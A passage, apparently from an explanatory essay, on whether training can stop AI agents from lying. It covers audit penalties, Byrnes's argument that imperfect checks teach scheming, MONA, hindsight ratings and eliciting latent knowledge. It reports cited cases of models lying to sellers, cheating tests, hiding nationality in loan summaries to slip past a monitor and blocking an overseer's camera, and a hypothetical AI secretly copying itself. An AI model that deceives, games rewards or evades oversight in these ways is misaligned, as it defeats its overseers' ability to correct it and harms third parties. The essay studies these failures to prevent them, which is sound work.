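The instructions are a simpler explanation for much of what happened in Vending-Bench. An agent told that only its bank balance matters may lie because it takes the instruction literally, whatever its training rewarded. In Kouremetis's study, telling models not to cheat, listing forbidden methods and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But wording does not account for everything, because eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

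Astra and Sol received the same task and behaved differently, which suggests that training of some kind was responsible. Vending-Bench doesn't show which part of the training it was, because developers combine human ratings, automatic checks and written principles in different ways and the benchmark tests only the finished product. It also doesn't show whether the businesses that use these agents would object to a bluff about a rival's price.

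A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on its final balances, leave a second copy unchanged, and count the lies each told to the same suppliers. Li and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison with small models that had access to a forbidden source of answers. Training on results made use of that source almost universal.

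## Does punishing the misconduct that is caught teach an AI to behave or to avoid being caught?

A developer who trains a shopping assistant on receipts can still read the full record of some purchases and punish any lies they find. Unlike belief-aware learning, this doesn't require knowing what the shopper suspects. Whether it teaches the assistant to be honest depends on which lies the developer misses.

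### How many lies must an auditor catch?

In the purchase example, a shopper who suspected one $60 bargain in ten valued a dishonest purchase at 35 and honest haggling at 20. Suppose an auditor catches a fraction d of the lies, and a caught lie scores −100 instead of 35. Lying then earns an average of

(1 − d) × 35 + d × (−100) = 35 − 135d.

This drops below 20 once d exceeds 15/135, or about 11%, so training will still favour honesty even if the auditor misses almost eight lies in nine.

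The penalty works this well because it is much larger than the harm. If a caught lie scored −10, its true value to the shopper, the auditor would have to catch a third of all lies. With the larger penalty, if the auditor wrongly condemns 5% of honest purchases, the average score for honesty falls to 14 and the share of lies it must catch rises to about 16%.

This calculation assumes all lies are equally easy to catch. But an auditor can disprove an invented quote by phoning the rival who supposedly gave it, while a false claim about what the assistant paid another supplier months ago may take hours to check. Suppose the auditor catches 30% of crude lies and 2% of subtle ones. Crude lies then earn −5.5 on average, honesty earns 20, and subtle lies earn about 32, so training discourages crude lies but favours subtle ones over honesty.

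The developer would get no warning from the overall detection rate. If nine tenths of the assistant's lies are crude at first, the auditor catches about 27% of all its lies, far above the 11% threshold. If the assistant then switches entirely to subtle lies, the auditor catches only 2%. A developer who counts caught lies will see a steep fall and may conclude that the assistant has become honest, even if it lies as often as before.

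The simulated booking assistant made a similar switch after a screen caught its false claims of success.

### Can a large enough penalty make up for rare detection?

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be heavier the less certain it is. Saunders applies this idea to AI training in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. He proposes finding a check with some chance, however small, of exposing any forbidden action, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that chance. For the lies that the auditor catches 2% of the time, any penalty above 715 would make honesty earn more reward on average.

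Saunders's example is an AI that writes essays using a library too large for its supervisor to read. The supervisor picks some books at random and checks whether the essay copies them. If the library holds 10,000 books and the supervisor reads ten, an essay copied from one book has a one in a thousand chance of being caught. If an undetected copy earns 1 point, a penalty of more than 999 points for a detected copy makes the expected score from copying negative.

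The proposal assumes that for every forbidden action, some possible check would expose it. If the assistant lies on a phone call that nobody recorded, the chance of detection may be zero, and no penalty can make up for that.

Saunders also assumes that the AI correctly understands how the penalty works. An AI that learns by trial and error can learn about the penalty only by receiving it, and until then each lie scores 35 points. With a 2% detection rate, the chance that the first hundred lies all go unpunished is 13%. With a detection rate of one in a thousand, it is 90%. The number of trials needed to estimate an average score to a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the variance of the score. If the penalty is just high enough to give lying and honesty the same average score, the AI must tell about 440 lies to estimate the average score for lying to within 5 points at a 2% detection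 rate, and about 9,000 at one in a thousand.

An AI that can plan might work out the expected penalty without receiving it, if it believes what the developer tells it about the audits. The developer could also show it staged examples of lies being punished. But those examples might teach it to avoid only the kinds of lies they show, and the developer may not think of the subtlest ones.

Saunders points out a further problem when an AI is unsure whether it is breaking the rules. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble some library book by accident than an essay on an obscure blog post is. So an AI facing a huge penalty for plagiarism might write about the blog post, even if the supervisor would value the Shakespeare essay more. It would also prefer actions whose possible faults are hard to detect.

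He suggests adjusting the penalty to how hard each offence is to detect. In the shopping example, lies that the auditor catches 30% of the time would need a penalty just above 15, compared with 715 for lies caught 2% of the time. This would remove the advantage of switching to subtler lies, but the auditor would need to know each lie's chance of detection. Saunders calls that assumption unrealistic and proposes using a low estimate instead, which makes the penalty heavier and so keeps the deterrent.

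### Byrnes's argument

Even if the penalties make honesty earn more reward than lying during training, the AI may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that it will in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025).

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions or the state of the world. RLHF rewards are behaviorist because the reward model scores the text that the AI produces. Rewards based on an auditor's reading of the AI's messages are also behaviorist. A reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the AI itself finds new.

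Byrnes starts from the premise that no check catches every violation, so the AI will sometimes be rewarded for lying. Those rewards conflict with the rule "do not lie" but fit the rule "do not lie if you might get caught". Penalties fit both rules, so only the second is consistent with everything the AI experiences. Byrnes expects the AI's motivation to settle on that rule over time.

Byrnes then expects the AI to extend this lesson to far more serious misconduct. Almost any task would be easier for an AI that had secretly released a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power to help it. An AI that had learned to value undetected rule-breaking would want to release such a copy if it could avoid being caught. Byrnes admits that this step is not certain, since reinforcement learning does not always find the most rewarding strategy.

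His argument is mainly about "brain-like AGI", a kind of AI that does not exist yet. It could invent technologies and carry out complex projects using learning methods similar to the human brain's. It would build a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from rewards which outcomes to pursue. He thinks the argument would also apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining (learning to predict text). He thought this was not true of the models available when he wrote.

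His conclusion is about what an AI would want to do. An AI that would escape if it could, but never gets the chance, still counts as "scheming" in his sense. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets a similarly demanding goal of preventing an AI from going rogue even when it could succeed. The shopping assistant faces a small version of this test whenever it writes to a seller and nobody will read the message.

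### Would an AI learn the broader lesson?

If a developer punishes enough lies, perhaps the AI will come to dislike lying in general. The developer could catch more lies by setting traps, which researchers call honeypots. For example, an auditor could pose as a seller who can't check a false quote.

Byrnes compares an AI trained this way to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still leave. He learned from the punishments which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free. Byrnes recommends honeypots for checking an AI's behaviour, but not as the main way to shape its motives.

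The comparison is weaker for an AI that did not start out wanting to lie. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, but the shopping assistant may learn to value lying only because some lies earned a reward. A developer who starts strict audits before the assistant learns to value lying may have a better chance of teaching it honesty.

Training might also favour a simple rule like "do not lie" over the same rule with an exception, but simplicity matters most when both rules earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, since both strategies worked in training. But if undetected lies earn more than honesty, the rewards favour the exception. Byrnes notes that MuZero, a game-playing AI, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man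 is bad except when they turn blue. An AI that can learn such an exception could also learn when it can lie without being caught.

A developer might instead train a reward model on many examples of good and bad conduct, so that it detects misconduct the auditor never saw. Byrnes replies that an AI able to fool people could also fool a model trained on their judgements. Reward models also tend to make mistakes on unfamiliar behaviour, and training will reinforce behaviour that they wrongly score highly.

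One commenter on the essay proposes that the reward model should estimate its own uncertainty and lower the score when uncertainty is high, for example by subtracting five standard deviations. The AI would then have a reason to investigate an unfamiliar plan cautiously before trying it. This could help when misconduct looks strange, but it would do less about a subtle lie that produces an ordinary $60 receipt, because the reward model might score it wrongly while estimating little uncertainty.

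### Do the checks have to be perfect?

One approach is to use AI evaluators, which could become more capable along with the AI they supervise. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, whose work helped popularise RLHF, as saying in 2022 that he was most optimistic about this approach. Byrnes concedes it might stop an AI from progressing gradually from small evasions to serious misconduct. But he argues that the evaluators would still miss some violations and might themselves be scheming.

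A commenter objected that the evaluators only need to be good enough that the AI cannot exploit them systematically. Developers could also start with trustworthy human supervisors and use each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to his original point about scheming evaluators and rewrote that part of the essay.

The shopping example supports the commenter's view of what evaluators have to achieve. With a penalty of 100, catching more than 11% of each kind of lie is enough to give honesty the higher expected reward. Missed lies do little damage if the AI cannot predict which ones the auditor will miss. The danger is a type of lie that the AI can recognise and the auditor usually misses. Auditors should therefore spend extra effort on the types they are worst at catching, even if they catch fewer lies overall.

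Byrnes could reply that the AI might still want to lie whenever it was sure it wouldn't be caught. He compares this to a child who enjoys climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space. Preventing the trip is easy, but preventing the desire would mean stopping every small climb. Because his claim is about motives, it is hard to refute, but it is also less relevant to how the assistant behaves. If the assistant can never tell which lies would go undetected, it may haggle honestly even when it wants to lie.

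*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train one AI on a large collection of experiments on another, so that it can answer developers' questions about the second AI's behaviour, such as whether the second AI has an objective it would not admit to. The plan may lead to better evaluators, but it does not yet provide evidence that they would catch the subtlest misconduct.

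Another objection from the comments is that an AI's rewards usually reflect what it did over a limited period, so training should encourage a secret bid for power only if the bid pays off within that period. The commenter thinks today's periods are too short for that, and considers Byrnes's conclusion far too confident. Byrnes replies that people make plans that extend far beyond the timescale of anything they have been rewarded for. For example, his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expects the periods to grow to one year or even ten years as developers train AI on longer tasks.

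The objection is a good reason to doubt that present training methods produce a desire to take over the world, but it does not apply to the shopping assistant, whose lie is rewarded within a single purchase.

### Why do present chatbots behave well?

Byrnes gives two reasons why chatbots trained on human approval are mostly not scheming already, as his argument might lead one to expect. First, RLHF adds little to a model's abilities, which come mainly from pretraining, and developers limit how far it can change the model. Without that limit, he says, the model would produce harmless nonsense, such as repeating the word "bean". Second, RLHF tends to reward short pieces of work, which gives the model less reason to make long-term plans.

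Byrnes is more worried about training with verifiable rewards. He notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects heavier use of such training to weaken the good habits models pick up from human writing in pretraining.

He is not much reassured by developers' efforts to stop this cheating. OpenAI's o3 told lies that were easy to spot, and developers know how to train away obvious misconduct. They can learn little from that success about the lies they cannot spot. Likewise, if the shopping assistant's audit catches fewer lies, the remaining ones may be subtler.

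Another commenter points out that an imperfect reward based on the AI's internal activity leaves a similar loophole, because the AI could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere. Byrnes partly agrees. He accepts that his argument applies to some rewards based on internal states, including curiosity, and says his essay's main shortcoming is that it lacks a detailed account of the exceptions.

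### When does training favour seeking reward?

Avoiding detection could be part of the general reward-seeking habit that Højmark and colleagues tested for in o3. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for measuring what makes such traits spread during training. They checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

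An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this might happen. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about how to earn reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills. Whichever approach scores higher becomes more common, and practice improves it. Learning in one environment can also carry over to others.

If the assistant learns to lower prices by inventing a quote from a rival, that trick won't help it write code. But asking "what will the grader check?" may help with both tasks, so practice on one can strengthen the habit on the other. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins in sufficiently varied training if it starts with an advantage in skill and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. It can win even if the AI rarely reasons this way at first, though each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the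 number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

The model assumes that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic. A commenter points out that it also leaves out the effort of learning a general skill. The author stresses that seeking reward does not always lead to bad behaviour, since an AI might consider what a good grader would want. Honesty also works across many environments, so varied training might favour it if every environment had good checks. But predictable gaps in those checks would favour working out where the gaps are.

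### Which premises have evidence?

Byrnes's premise that checks miss some misconduct is hard to dispute, and there is good evidence that training can teach models to exploit the gaps. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four games with loopholes, including one about following rules only in certain contexts. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without any instruction to cheat. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, though this misconduct is still somewhat incoherent.

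The evidence that such training produces a general tendency to seek reward is mixed. Later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat that experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that training with verifiable rewards won't always make a model seek reward.

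There is also evidence that good conduct can spread beyond the cases that training covers. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness. The trained version of GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas it had not trained on and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker in other models. These results support the hope that an AI can learn a broader lesson from examples, but rewarding honesty that raters can recognise is easier than teaching honesty when some lies still earn reward.

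The step from small undetected violations to a desire for world takeover has the least support, because it rests mainly on analogies with people and on assumptions about an AI that nobody has built. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is far from certain that AIs will develop motives centred on scoring well, partly because developers can use inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it counts as following instructions instead of breaking rules.

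Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that this technique might backfire. A model could still learn to seek reward, but only in situations that resemble its training. Researchers cannot yet predict which lesson it will learn.

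## Would it help to show raters the steps, or to let them judge later?

An audit skips most purchases, so the assistant is still rewarded for any lies it told while making them. A developer could instead give raters more information. Raters could read the assistant's messages to sellers, wait to see how a purchase turns out, or approve a tactic before the assistant uses it. If that costs too much, they could examine a few purchases thoroughly and rate the rest by the receipt.

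### Scoring the steps

Outcome-based feedback scores the result of work, while process-based feedback scores the steps that led to it. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun urge developers to push for process-based training now, while it is still unclear which kind of training the most powerful systems will use.

A shopper who reads the assistant's messages can give a low score to a threat of bad reviews, even if the threat won a discount. They may still miss a false quote. Reading one simulated year of Vending-Bench would also take a person 50 to 100 hours at a minute per message, although a reward model trained on a sample of the person's scores could score most of the messages.

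Scoring each step doesn't by itself remove the incentive to misbehave, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Suppose the assistant asks a seller to switch from email to an unrecorded phone call, then lies on the phone and saves $20. The rater sees no point in the call and gives the request a score of 0. Training still credits the request with the later $20, so the assistant learns to negotiate by phone.

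Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to break this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team works at Google DeepMind. Under MONA, the score for an action is

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to, and training ignores all later rewards. The request for a phone call therefore keeps its score of 0.

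The phone scheme is what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps. MONA removes the incentive for such schemes even if the overseer never discovers them, but it does not help with misconduct that earns a high reward in a single step. For example, an email that cites a false quote from a cheaper rival looks like good bargaining and earns high approval if the overseer can't tell that the quote is false.

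### Loans, tests and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. The task closest to a hidden side effect involved loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer only 70% of the time. A model could therefore earn a higher score by secretly encoding nationality in the rewritten text.

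Ordinary training taught the model to do this through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that her expenses left very little disposable income. The monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, whose score was about the best possible without using nationality.

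The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still used coded language. They suspect it tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

In the second task, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Feedback on the tests covered whether they were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, and its programs passed them easily but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower training score but better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the starting point was unusual.

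The last task was a grid game. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent delivered one box as intended. Adding noise to the overseer's forecasts made MONA less reliable, though letting the agent plan a few steps ahead could restore good performance without bringing back the cheating.

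MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the score that a fixed copy of the model achieved when it made the decision. Nationality reappeared in the summaries, because a slanted summary now earned approval if it led the copy to the right answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the open question of how far approval can depend on results before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

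### What does MONA give up?

Byrnes, who expects imperfect penalties to teach an AI to avoid detection, accepts that this kind of training solves the narrow problem it addresses. But in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he objects that it would make a highly capable AI much less useful.

He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not worked on the project can't easily tell. Training rewards the AI only for impressing the auditor, so the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million that look similarly reasonable. That might require redoing much of the project.

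An overseer would also reject good ideas that nobody understands yet. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would have had difficulty producing it. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approvals are ideal, and that approvals based on how well an expert would do after each action yield a policy at least as good as the expert's. But the proofs assume that the overseer can correctly value the consequences of each action, which Byrnes doubts.

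An overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an action could consult a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the action will turn out. This allows more ambitious plans but can also reintroduce misconduct. In the loan task, traders might notice the coded nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why.

Byrnes also expects the AI to learn to persuade its auditors. Its explanations might gradually become manipulative, and then false where auditors can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power. But it is the main problem for the shopping assistant, because the harm there is a lie in a single email.

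Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They designed it for much more capable AI, and for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

### Judging with hindsight

Raters who judge later could consider harm that takes time to appear, such as the effects of the transplant patient's missed dose. But developers can't always wait, and it would be wrong to let people suffer serious harm just to collect better feedback.

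Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model predicts what happens next, and the rater sees that prediction before judging the chatbot. The researchers don't use the chatbot's advice to predict the outcome, so if the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the rater still finds out that it doesn't.

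The main test was a shopping task. The chatbot could see a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. The score was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,200 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $900 would score 0.75.

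Language models played the customers during training. With immediate ratings, a Llama-2-7B chatbot achieved almost perfect satisfaction, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71 on average. When the rater judged in hindsight, after learning only whether the product met the requirement, purchases scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, though less accurately.

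The researchers then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This result is stronger evidence than the simulation, though the participants judged finished chatbots and did not provide the feedback used to train them.

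Hindsight has to extend far enough to include the harm. Suppose each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can change the measured difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3 after ten steps of hindsight and less than 0.05 after fifty. A simulation also has to predict the harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture a long chain of causes.

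Even a perfect forecast of the buyer's experience leaves out harm to other people. The purchase score counts only whether the product suits the buyer and what it cost. If the shopping assistant lied to get a $60 price, the shopper would still give a high rating after the goods arrived and worked. A developer could simulate the seller's experience too, but the simulator would need the assistant's messages and information about which claims were false, which the shopper lacks.

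Farquhar and colleagues disagree with this approach more broadly. They regard a chatbot's flattering answer as single-step reward hacking and think developers should address it by improving oversight. They argue that showing raters the outcome risks rewarding multi-step schemes, as happened in the loan task when they let results influence the approvals. Hindsight seems better when the main danger is that an AI misleads people about the future, and MONA when the AI can make a bad plan produce a good-looking result, as the shopping assistant does when it moves to the phone.

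### Asking before acting

A shopper who approves each tactic in advance can prevent harm instead of only discouraging it next time. The assistant might ask, "May I tell the seller that a rival offered half the price?" The shopper could then notice a harmful tactic before it hurts anyone, including a third party.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps notes on each user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't resolve it, the agent asks the user before acting. It also updates its notes when the user corrects a mistake afterwards.

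Suppose a fraction γ of T tasks is ambiguous and the user's preferences don't change. (This γ is not the discount in the hindsight formula.) The researchers show that an agent that never asks questions makes mistakes in proportion to γT. If it asks k questions on each ambiguous task, and each question has m answers that divide the possibilities evenly, the expected number of mistakes on those tasks grows at most in proportion to γT / m^k. Three such yes-or-no questions per task therefore reduce this limit to an eighth.

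They tested this with 20 simulated online shoppers. The agent had to choose one of three products, or none if all were unsuitable. After a period of learning, it had to choose using only its notes. The researchers then changed the shoppers' preferences, let the agent learn again and repeated the test.

| How the agent learned | Correct choices, original preferences | Correct choices, changed preferences |
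|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking questions helped, but corrections helped more. In a similar test with household tasks, the agent that only asked questions fell from 54.1% to 35.7% after preferences changed, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory. Once it had written confident notes, it no longer detected ambiguity and rarely asked, even though it was often wrong.

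These results concern uncertainty about what the user wants. The agent might ask which camera features a shopper wanted, but the experiment did not test whether it would ask permission to deceive the shop. An assistant that is sure the shopper wants the lowest price may lie without asking anything first. To catch lies, a developer would need to require approval for certain kinds of action, such as any threat or any claim about a rival's price, however confident the assistant is.

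Asking for approval takes up the shopper's attention. If the assistant asks forty times while buying a kettle, the shopper may start approving requests without reading them. The shopper also needs to know that the rival's offer is invented, so approval works only if the assistant admits this or somebody else checks the offer.

### A few full inspections

If nobody can examine every purchase closely, a developer could pay for a few full inspections and combine them with many cheap ratings of receipts. An inspector could read all the messages, compare the quotes with real offers and phone the sellers. These checks can expose almost any harm that has already happened and left a trace, including harm to third parties. The inspections give a reward model accurate examples to learn from, whereas random penalties use occasional inspections to deter lies.

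Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between accurate and cheap labels for text-classification tasks, such as judging answers to science questions. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, and they assumed each one cost a tenth as much as an accurate label. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones.

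The best split between cheap and accurate labels depended on the budget. Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget could cover at most 64 accurate ones. A mixture worked best when it could cover about 256 to 512, and buying only accurate labels worked best at 1,024 or more. In one comparison with a budget of 257, the best mixture was about nine cheap labels to every accurate one, and the model was right 77% of the time. Using the accurate labels on the examples where the model's predictions were least certain gave 79%, but the difference could be due to chance.

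Some evidence also suggests that larger models need fewer accurate labels. Between 256 and 1,024 accurate labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge on a set of exam questions, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. This is encouraging for oversight, because a capable model may already be able to detect lies and need only a few examples to learn to give them low scores.

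The shopping assistant is a harder problem than these tasks. The cheap labels in the experiment contained mistakes but still pointed towards the right answer on average. A trusting shopper's ratings of $60 receipts consistently reward lying, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

For this reason, the developer shouldn't simply pool the two kinds of rating. If they averaged the ratings in the purchase example, they would have to inspect more than a third of purchases before honesty scored higher than lying, as would an auditor who scores each caught lie at its true value. It would be better to train a reward model on the complete records of the inspected purchases, so that it learns to recognise lies and can mark them down in all purchases.

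The inspections must then include some lies. If the assistant lies in 5% of its purchases, 60 random inspections have about a 95% chance of including at least one lie. If it lies in 1%, the developer needs about 300 inspections for the same chance, and many more to learn what different lies look like. The inspections also have to continue during training, because the assistant may start telling new kinds of lies. Mallen and Belrose did not test agents that change their behaviour in response to the labels, so their results don't show how many inspections this would take.

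### When the rater gains from the lie

All of these methods depend on the shopper objecting to the lie after learning about it. But the lie saves the shopper money at somebody else's expense.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked people which negotiating tactics they would allow. They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 741 who passed an attention check. Some participants imagined negotiating for themselves over something important, such as a car, a home or the terms of a new business, and others imagined programming a bot to do it. They then rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this").

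People accepted deceptive tactics more readily from a bot than from themselves, with average ratings of 4.17 and 3.86. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). It came mainly from people with little negotiating experience, while experienced negotiators accepted deception about equally in both cases.

The researchers' measure of deception included hiding one's real limit and pretending to be angry, as well as making false statements. Across both groups, withholding information was rated 5.09 on average and misrepresentation only 3.69, so many participants would probably still reject an invented quote. The negotiations were also imaginary, and earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues had found that people treated others more fairly when acting through a programmed agent. The study does show that developers can't assume shoppers will hold a bot to a higher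 standard than themselves, though it doesn't show that most shoppers would approve of lying.

How people give instructions may also matter. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to specify each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

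A shopper who asks an assistant to buy something as cheaply as possible is giving it a general goal. Some shoppers might permit less lying if they had to approve each message, though Köbis and colleagues compared ways of giving instructions, not ways of approving a machine's proposals. If a shopper reads a lie and still approves the message, the developer will need a standard that does not come from the shopper, such as a rule against false quotes or a rating from the seller.

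## Can an AI be trained to report what its raters cannot see?

A shopper who can't see the assistant's messages could ask it, "Did you lie to the seller?" An honest answer would reveal what the receipt doesn't show. But the developer has to train the assistant to answer honestly, and the person who scores its answers may not know whether it lied.

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a general form of this difficulty, which he called the informed oversight problem. An agent chooses an action, and an overseer scores it. If the agent knows something about the action that the overseer doesn't, the score can be wrong even when the overseer is more capable.

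The usual example is an essay that A copies from a library book that the supervisor, B, hasn't read. B may be a better writer and critic than A and still miss the copying, because B would need to know about that particular book to recognise it.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gives a cleaner example using a one-way function, such as SHA-256. This kind of function turns any input into a random-looking string. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input. Call the function O, and suppose B wants a string made from an input that begins with 111. A picks some x, computes y = O(111x) and hands over y. B can't tell how the input began, so B has no basis for scoring one string above another. In this case A can solve the problem by handing over x too, since B can then compute O(111x) and see that it matches.

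Now suppose B wants a string that does not come from 111 followed by a short x. A should produce one at random, but could cheat by choosing a short x and computing O(111x). B can't tell the difference, and this time an honest A has no proof to offer, because someone would have to try every short x, and there are about 10^30 strings of 100 binary digits. Only a cheating A has a short proof, the x it used, and revealing that would show that it cheated.

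A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out this difference and asks how an overseer could get an agent to reveal the evidence against its own action. The shopping assistant can support a true claim about a rival's price by forwarding the rival's offer. It can't easily prove that it told no lies in four hundred messages, but if it did lie, it could prove that with a single message.

### Paying for explanations

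A rater could ask the AI to explain each action and add a bonus for informative explanations. But Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the AI loses points whenever a good explanation makes the action look worse.

In the purchase example, a hidden lie scores 35, an admitted lie scores −10 and honest haggling scores 20. Admitting the lie therefore lowers the score by 45 points. No bonus for explaining makes honest haggling the best choice, because an honest purchase involves nothing surprising to explain and so doesn't earn the bonus. The assistant does best by lying and keeping quiet if the bonus is less than 45, and by lying and then explaining if it is more.

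Saunders suggests that the overseer should score each action before reading its explanation, but draw on all earlier explanations. The first time the assistant invents a rival's quote, it scores 35 for the bargain and earns a bonus for explaining the trick. The next time, the overseer recognises the trick and gives the purchase a low score, with no bonus for repeating the explanation. Training treats each purchase separately, so the assistant gains nothing by saving a trick for later.

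Rewarding an AI for explaining its tricks works only if the explanations help the overseer recognise similar tricks. A shopper who learns that a rival's quote can be invented can start asking to see the rival's offer, but if they see only receipts, they can only become more suspicious of every bargain. Saunders adds that an AI may be able to use a trick before it can explain it well, and that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes it harder for the AI to learn to explain.

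### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. The title, shortened to ELK, names the problem of getting the model to report what it knows about unseen events.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarises the main example, in which a vault contains a diamond. A predictor takes in the vault's video feed and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, then predicts the later video. A planner looks for plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond. One such plan puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so a thief could take the real diamond without changing the video. The owners would approve of the predicted video, although the predictor may have had to account for the screen to produce it.

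The owners could train a reporter to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can score its answer to "Is the diamond still there?" only when they know the answer themselves. An honest reporter, which passes on what the predictor has worked out, would get a perfect score. So would a reporter that works out what the owners would conclude from the video. But when the screen is in place, only the honest reporter would say that the diamond has gone.

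*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the original names for these reporters, "direct translator" and "human simulator". A more general name for the second is "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator may be another AI or a computer program.

### What counts as an honest answer

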